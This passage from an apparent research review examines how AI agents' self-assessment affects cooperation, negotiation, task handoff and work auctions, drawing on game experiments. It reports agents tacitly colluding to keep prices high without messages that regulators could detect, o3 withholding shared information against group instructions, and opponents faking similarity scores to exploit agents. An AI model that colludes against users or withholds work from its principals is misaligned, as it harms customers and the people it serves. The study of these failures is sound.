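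Two identical programs that read the same text can't reliably choose differently. At best they can choose at random, and with two options they will differ half the time. The frontier models did much better than the open ones in these games, so something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but also describe running the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models could see those labels, they could have followed a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". Such a label is easy to add to a real system, and may help a team of copies more than better self-knowledge would.

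The prisoner's dilemma results need similar caution. Most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, but two agents choosing at random would score 0.5 with the payoffs from the shared cluster, so these scores don't necessarily show partial cooperation between copies. The study also didn't test models that believed they were playing a different model, so it can't show how much of any score comes from knowing that the opponent is a copy.

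Performance was worse in larger groups. The open models also played in two teams of two or three agents each, and when every agent had three possible actions, nearly all the scores fell below the equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest this is because an agent with one partner has to predict only one choice, while an agent in a team has to predict how its teammates will divide among the actions.

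Similarity scores can mislead agents in games where they need to act differently from each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The best result for a driver is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is a crash. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemma always went straight when the score was 0 per cent, apparently because it reasoned that a completely different driver would do the opposite. But both drivers see the same score, so they crash if both reason this way. Gemma should have concluded from the score only that its own choice was no guide to the other driver's.

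Kundu and colleagues cite research in which models from different companies made similar strategic decisions, so agents that aren't copies of each other may also crowd into the same choice.

### From games to deployments

Za and colleagues used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 game scenarios to predict what it would do in new ones, and on average their predictions accounted for about half of the variation. However, the new scenarios were also games. An agent at work rarely receives a table of payoffs, a complete list of its options and a statement of how similar the other party is. It first has to notice that it faces a cooperation problem, which the experiments don't test.

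An agent also has to decide whether to believe a claim that another agent is similar to it. An opponent could tell a purchasing agent that they are 95 per cent similar, wait for it to cooperate and then exploit it. Several models responded to similarity scores based on coin tosses, so the opponent wouldn't need a convincing measurement. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify. They also point out that future models may learn to recognise the deception from published experiments, which would make the test less useful.

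Even when a score is accurate, cooperation between agents may be bad for everyone else. In the traveller's dilemma, two competing sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, which benefits them but hurts their customers. Gemini did this when its similarity score was high. Kundu and colleagues name collusion against users or third parties as a risk of similarity signals, and add that many similar agents may fail in the same way at once, for instance in financial markets. Authorities that investigate price-fixing often look for messages between the companies, but two agents can keep prices high without sending any if each expects the other to reason alike.

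## Misjudging oneself in bargaining, promises and teamwork

Agents that reason alike may cooperate without communicating. But most agents that meet will reason differently and have to negotiate, which requires each to know how strong its position is, what it wants and what it can deliver.

### Disputes that cost both sides

Suppose two agents can share a programming contract worth 1 or compete for all of it. If they compete, each builds a prototype at a cost of *c*, and the client gives the whole contract to the better one. Agent A thinks it would win with probability *p*. It expects *p* − *c* from competing, so it won't accept a smaller share. Agent B puts A's chance at *q*. B expects 1 − *q* − *c* from competing, so it will let A have at most *q* + *c*. A deal exists only if

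*p* − *c* ≤ *q* + *c*, or *p* − *q* ≤ 2*c*

The model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), where the parties are states and competing means war. If both sides agree on A's chance of winning, they can always find a deal, because competing wastes 2*c*.

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *q* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. A demands at least 0.6 and B offers at most 0.5, so they compete and end up with 0.8 between them. If A's true chance is 0.55, competing earns A 0.45 and B 0.35 on average. Splitting the contract 0.55 to 0.45 would have given each of them 0.1 more. Each agent overrates itself by 0.15, and correcting either error would have made a deal possible.

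The agents could try to settle the disagreement by talking. *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that essentially two things can stop rational parties from finding a bargain they would both prefer to fighting. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to the bargain. Honesty doesn't solve the further problem of an agent that misjudges itself. A can sincerely report its estimate of 0.7, but B can't tell whether A is bluffing, and would be wrong to believe the estimate. Results of past competitions that both agents can check would help more.

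An agent that underrates itself reaches deals more easily, but it may accept less than it could get by competing. If A estimates its chance of winning at 0.3 when it is really 0.55, it will accept a share of 0.2, although competing would earn it 0.45 on average.

This remains theory for AI agents. Studies have found that models are overconfident about programming tasks, which makes such errors plausible, but no one seems to have published an experiment that changes an agent's estimate of its own strength and measures how many deals fail.

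### Not knowing one's own ranking

An agent that doesn't know what it prefers will miss trades. Suppose it has to reconcile spreadsheets and another agent has to draft invitations, and each would rather do the other's job. If the first agent wrongly believes that it prefers spreadsheets, it turns down the swap and both keep the job they like less. An agent with circular preferences has no ranking to report.

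An agent that does know its ranking may gain by misreporting it. Suppose agents A and B have to agree on a delivery day. A prefers Monday, then Tuesday, then Friday, while B prefers Tuesday, then Monday, then Friday. A mediator gives two points to each agent's first choice and one to its second, picks the day with the most points and settles ties at random. If both are honest, Monday and Tuesday tie with three points each. If only A lies, by ranking Tuesday last, Monday wins by three points to two. But if B also lies, by ranking Monday last, all three days get two points, and a third of the time the mediator picks Friday, which both agents like least.

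Negotiation experiments mostly vary what agents know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their partner valued. The agents represented this accurately in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They conceded on what the partner cared about without consistently asking for gains on what mattered most to themselves, and the opening offers largely determined the result. The agents may have known their own priorities and still failed to use them.

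*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models captured more of the available gains in supply negotiations and more reliably avoided contracts that would have left them worse off. The models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show that self-knowledge caused the better outcomes.

### Promises an agent can't keep

Suppose an agent promises to finish a set of tests by Friday, thinking it has a 90 per cent chance of success when the true figure is 40 per cent. It will break 60 per cent of such promises, as will an agent that could always finish but only bothers to 40 per cent of the time. A partner that sees only whether the tests arrive can't tell incompetence from bad faith. The two problems need different remedies, because a penalty may make the unwilling agent work, but at best it teaches the overconfident one to promise less.

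*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the same problem in a model of a future labour market for agents. The client can't see the agent's ability or effort, so it can pay only based on the result. The paper also assumes that an agent's estimate of its own ability is generally more accurate than its reputation, because the agent also has private information. There is reason to doubt this for current models. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model and an outside analyst the same record of the model's behaviour, the analyst made better predictions than the model.

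Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated inability from failure to help. Ten agents running on the same model played for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information spread among the agents. An agent could ask for pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks. Sending had no penalty and earned the sender nothing, and the instructions told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks.

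The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the models mainly had to answer them, so a poor result suggested withholding. When software answered all the requests, the models only had to ask and submit, so a poor result suggested incompetence. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the program's total.

| | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
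|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

With nothing automated, o3 did badly because it didn't share information, even though it could do the work. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information but wasn't capable enough to do well. In its private reasoning, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game rewarded bargaining. A bonus of 10 per cent of a task's value for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the program's total, but raised Gemini's by only a tenth.

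The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 95 per cent of requests in ordinary play, but its output fell by two-thirds when requests were automated. An agent that was simply unwilling to share should have done badly in both conditions. The software asked every holder for every missing piece, so o3-mini may have coped poorly with the number of requests. If so, the automated condition doesn't isolate willingness to share as cleanly as intended.

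Yadav and colleagues didn't measure self-knowledge. Researchers could connect the experiment to promises by asking each model beforehand how many requests it would answer and how many tasks it would finish. They could then automate one side to find out which forecast was wrong.

### When to hand a task on

An agent in a team may be able to hand a difficult task to a better-qualified helper. Suppose success earns the team 1 point, the helper succeeds with probability 0.8, and handing the task over takes 0.1 points off the score. Handing it over then earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average. If the agent keeps the task, the average score equals its own probability of success, so it should keep the task only if that probability exceeds 0.7.

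If the agent believes its chance of success is 0.73 when it is actually 0.35, it keeps the task and gives up half the value it could have had. The first figure is GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate after finishing its repairs in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, and the second is its actual success rate.

Misjudgement does harm here only when the agent's estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of 0.7. An agent that estimates 0.65 when the true value is 0.35 is badly overconfident, but it still hands the task over, as it should. An agent that estimates 0.6 when the true value is 0.9 hands over a task it should have kept, and loses 0.2.

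Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a general version of this rule. If *q* is the helper's chance of success, *γ* the cost of handing over and *L* the cost of a wrong answer, an agent that has finished its work should hand over when its own chance is below

*q* − *γ*/*L*

An agent partway through a task should also count the work it would save by handing over. If that work is valued at 0.05, the threshold in the example rises to 0.75. The agent may also have a reason to wait, since a few more steps can show whether the attempt is going well. Shaikh proves that an agent with a mistaken estimate loses at most *L* times the average size of the error, provided it uses the threshold at which keeping and handing over are equally good. In the example, the error is 0.38 and the loss is 0.35.

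Shaikh's small test paired a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion weights with a helper that had 7 billion. Alone, the small model solved 62 per cent of 257 Python tasks and the helper 81 per cent. While the small model wrote, a formula fitted to its past results estimated its chance of success from the probabilities of the tokens it produced. The system handed 37 per cent of the tasks to the helper, on average less than a third of the way through, and solved 75 per cent overall. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because it cut off many failing attempts. That comparison doesn't account for the extra computation the larger model needs for each token.

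The helper also solved only 54 (56 per cent) of the 97 tasks that the small model had failed. A helper's overall success rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it does on the tasks it receives. If the helper in the example solved only 56 per cent of the tasks it received, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.46.

### Routing by self-assessment

Wang and Shu's *MetaCogAgent* (2026) uses agents' reports of their own confidence, whereas a separate program read the signal from Shaikh's small model. The system has three GPT-4 agents, one instructed for reasoning, one for looking up knowledge and one for coding. Tasks go to the agents in turn, regardless of subject. Before starting, an agent rates its confidence, and the system combines this rating (60 per cent of the weight) with the agent's past success on similar tasks. If the result is below 0.5, the other agents rate themselves too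 and the most confident one takes the task. If none reaches 0.5, all three answer and vote. The required score rises when the agent's rating and its past success differ widely.

On 700 tasks that Wang and Shu made with GPT-4, this system was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for a single agent and 77.1 per cent when all three agents always voted. Without the agents' own ratings, accuracy fell to 78.1 per cent. This is direct evidence that self-reports can help a team, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the system learned from the correct answers as it went along and the simpler systems didn't. The efficiency figure is also doubtful. Wang and Shu count 1,382 calls to the model, but one call to rate each task and one to do it would add up to at least 1,400.

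Another approach is to assign requests without using models' self-assessments. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposed routing each kind of request to the model that people have most often preferred for it. Gu showed that the kind of request helps predict which model people will prefer, but didn't test the routing in actual teamwork.

### Auctions for work

Auctions can worsen overconfidence because they select for it. If one agent has a 60 per cent chance of success and reports 65 per cent, and another has a 50 per cent chance and reports 90 per cent, the weaker agent gets the job.

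*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) compared such an auction with and without a correction to the models' reported confidence. In each test, two models reported how confident they were of solving each part of a problem, and the system gave the part to the model with the higher confidence, using cost mainly to break ties. In the corrected version, a program trained on earlier results first adjusted the reported confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

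| Test | Better single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (maths with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

When the auction used the models' raw confidence, it did worse than the better model alone on four of the five tests. Correcting the confidence improved all five results, though AIME has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. The experiment shows that more accurate estimates of ability can improve a team's results, but not that the models know themselves better, since the correction came from outside the models.

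Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, came closer to varying self-knowledge itself. Six models estimated their chance of fixing each of 93 software bugs, and the researchers turned the estimates into bids. An agent that earns its price only if it succeeds, and loses $2 if it fails, breaks even at a price of

(token cost + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *p* is its estimated chance of success. It won the job if its bid was below a random limit between zero and one dollar.

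Underconfidence sharply reduced earnings in this market. GPT-5.2 fixed 81 per cent of the bugs but estimated 63 per cent on average. An estimate of 63 per cent leads to a bid of at least $1.17, which can never win, while an estimate of 81 per cent leads to a bid of about 48 cents plus the token cost. GPT-5.2 won 5 per cent of its auctions and earned less than a cent per task, compared with 39 cents for an agent that knew exactly which bugs it could fix. Gemini 3 Pro also fixed 81 per cent but estimated 93 per cent. It won 85 per cent of its auctions and earned 30 cents per task, more than any other model. Its low bids won some jobs at prices that didn't cover the risk, but it missed few good ones.

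Fradkin and Krishnan then told each model its success rate on the other tasks and how far off its estimates had been. The calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit hardly changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents. Knowing its success rate helps a model set its overall confidence, but the researchers think the main weakness is in predicting which bugs it can fix, and the success rate doesn't help with that.

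The models also bid for 50 real jobs. The group fixed 28 bugs with the information about their record and 23 without it. But in an earlier run without it, the group had fixed 29, so the apparent gain could be chance.

### Relying on an imperfect partner

An agent also has to judge its partner before handing work over. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this with 324 scenarios, such as choosing between two advisers or deciding whether to check a colleague's work. Each scenario required three successive decisions, and the rules gave all the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97 per cent of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57 to 82 per cent.

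Models often paid for checks that weren't worth the price. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, a trial cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol paid for it. For 61 of the 108 needless checks, no result could have led to a better decision.

Some models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. An agent that uses one adviser finds out whether that adviser was right, while an agent that uses two at once may find out only that at least one of them was. In 15 scenarios, the clearer feedback was worth a slightly higher cost at first. Sol accepted that cost every time, Sonnet once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never.

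For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, so the models did not have to estimate them. This corrected six of Haiku's eight mistakes but led to five new ones. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones. These probabilities concerned the partner, but the result suggests that an agent may also know its own exact chance of success and still make the wrong decision about whether to hand a task over.

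### When better self-knowledge does harm

An agent that learns how strong it is may bargain harder. In the earlier example, the contract is worth 1 and competing for it costs each side 0.1. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.7, but A believes it is 0.5 and B believes it is 0.4. A will accept 0.4 and B will offer up to 0.5, so they can agree. If only A learns the truth, it demands at least 0.6 and they can no longer agree. By competing, A gets 0.6 on average, more than B would have offered, but B gets only 0.2, and together they lose 0.2. A deal becomes possible again if B sees the same evidence.

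When agents know their own ability and clients don't, a client can also fail to hire a good agent. Suppose half of all agents are able, do work worth 0.9 to a client on average and could earn 0.7 elsewhere. The other half are weak, do work worth 0.3 on average and could earn 0.2 elsewhere. If neither agents nor clients can tell which is which, a fee of 0.5 suits everyone, because an average agent does work worth 0.6 and could earn 0.45 elsewhere. If only the agents know, the able ones refuse any fee below 0.7. A client who offered that much would also attract the weak agents and lose money, so only the weak agents find work. Paying by results solves the problem in this example. If a success is worth 1, and able agents succeed 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 30 per cent, both kinds will accept 0.85 per success and the client still makes a profit.

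Accurate self-prediction can also make threats more effective. Suppose A threatens to cut B off from a shared database unless B gives up 2 points. If A carried out the threat, A would lose 1 point and B would lose 3. B should give in if it thinks the chance that A will act is above two-thirds. If A often backs down after making threats, B will learn to ignore them. An agent that can predict its own behaviour can make only the threats it will carry out, and so earn a reputation that makes others give in. If two such agents threaten each other and neither yields, each loses 4 points. But an agent that knows it would back down has less reason to make the threat.

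These three harms are theoretical, and so is the possibility that an agent loses its reason to cooperate with a copy of itself if it can predict its own choice too well. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), in which agents were given more information about the other side. The agents always knew their own values, so the study didn't vary self-knowledge, but it shows that better-informed agents can reach worse results together. Erdogan and colleagues contrast this with Blackwell's 1953 result that a single decision-maker who chooses optimally can't lose from extra information, because they can always ignore it. In a negotiation, the information also changes what the other side does.

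In one market, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price. When the agents knew only how the others ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 97 per cent. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, the figures fell to 64 and 62 per cent, because the agents demanded better prices, so fewer pairs could trade. The effect depends on the model and the market. When pairs of agents exchanged goods through conversation, exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98 to 91 per cent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent.
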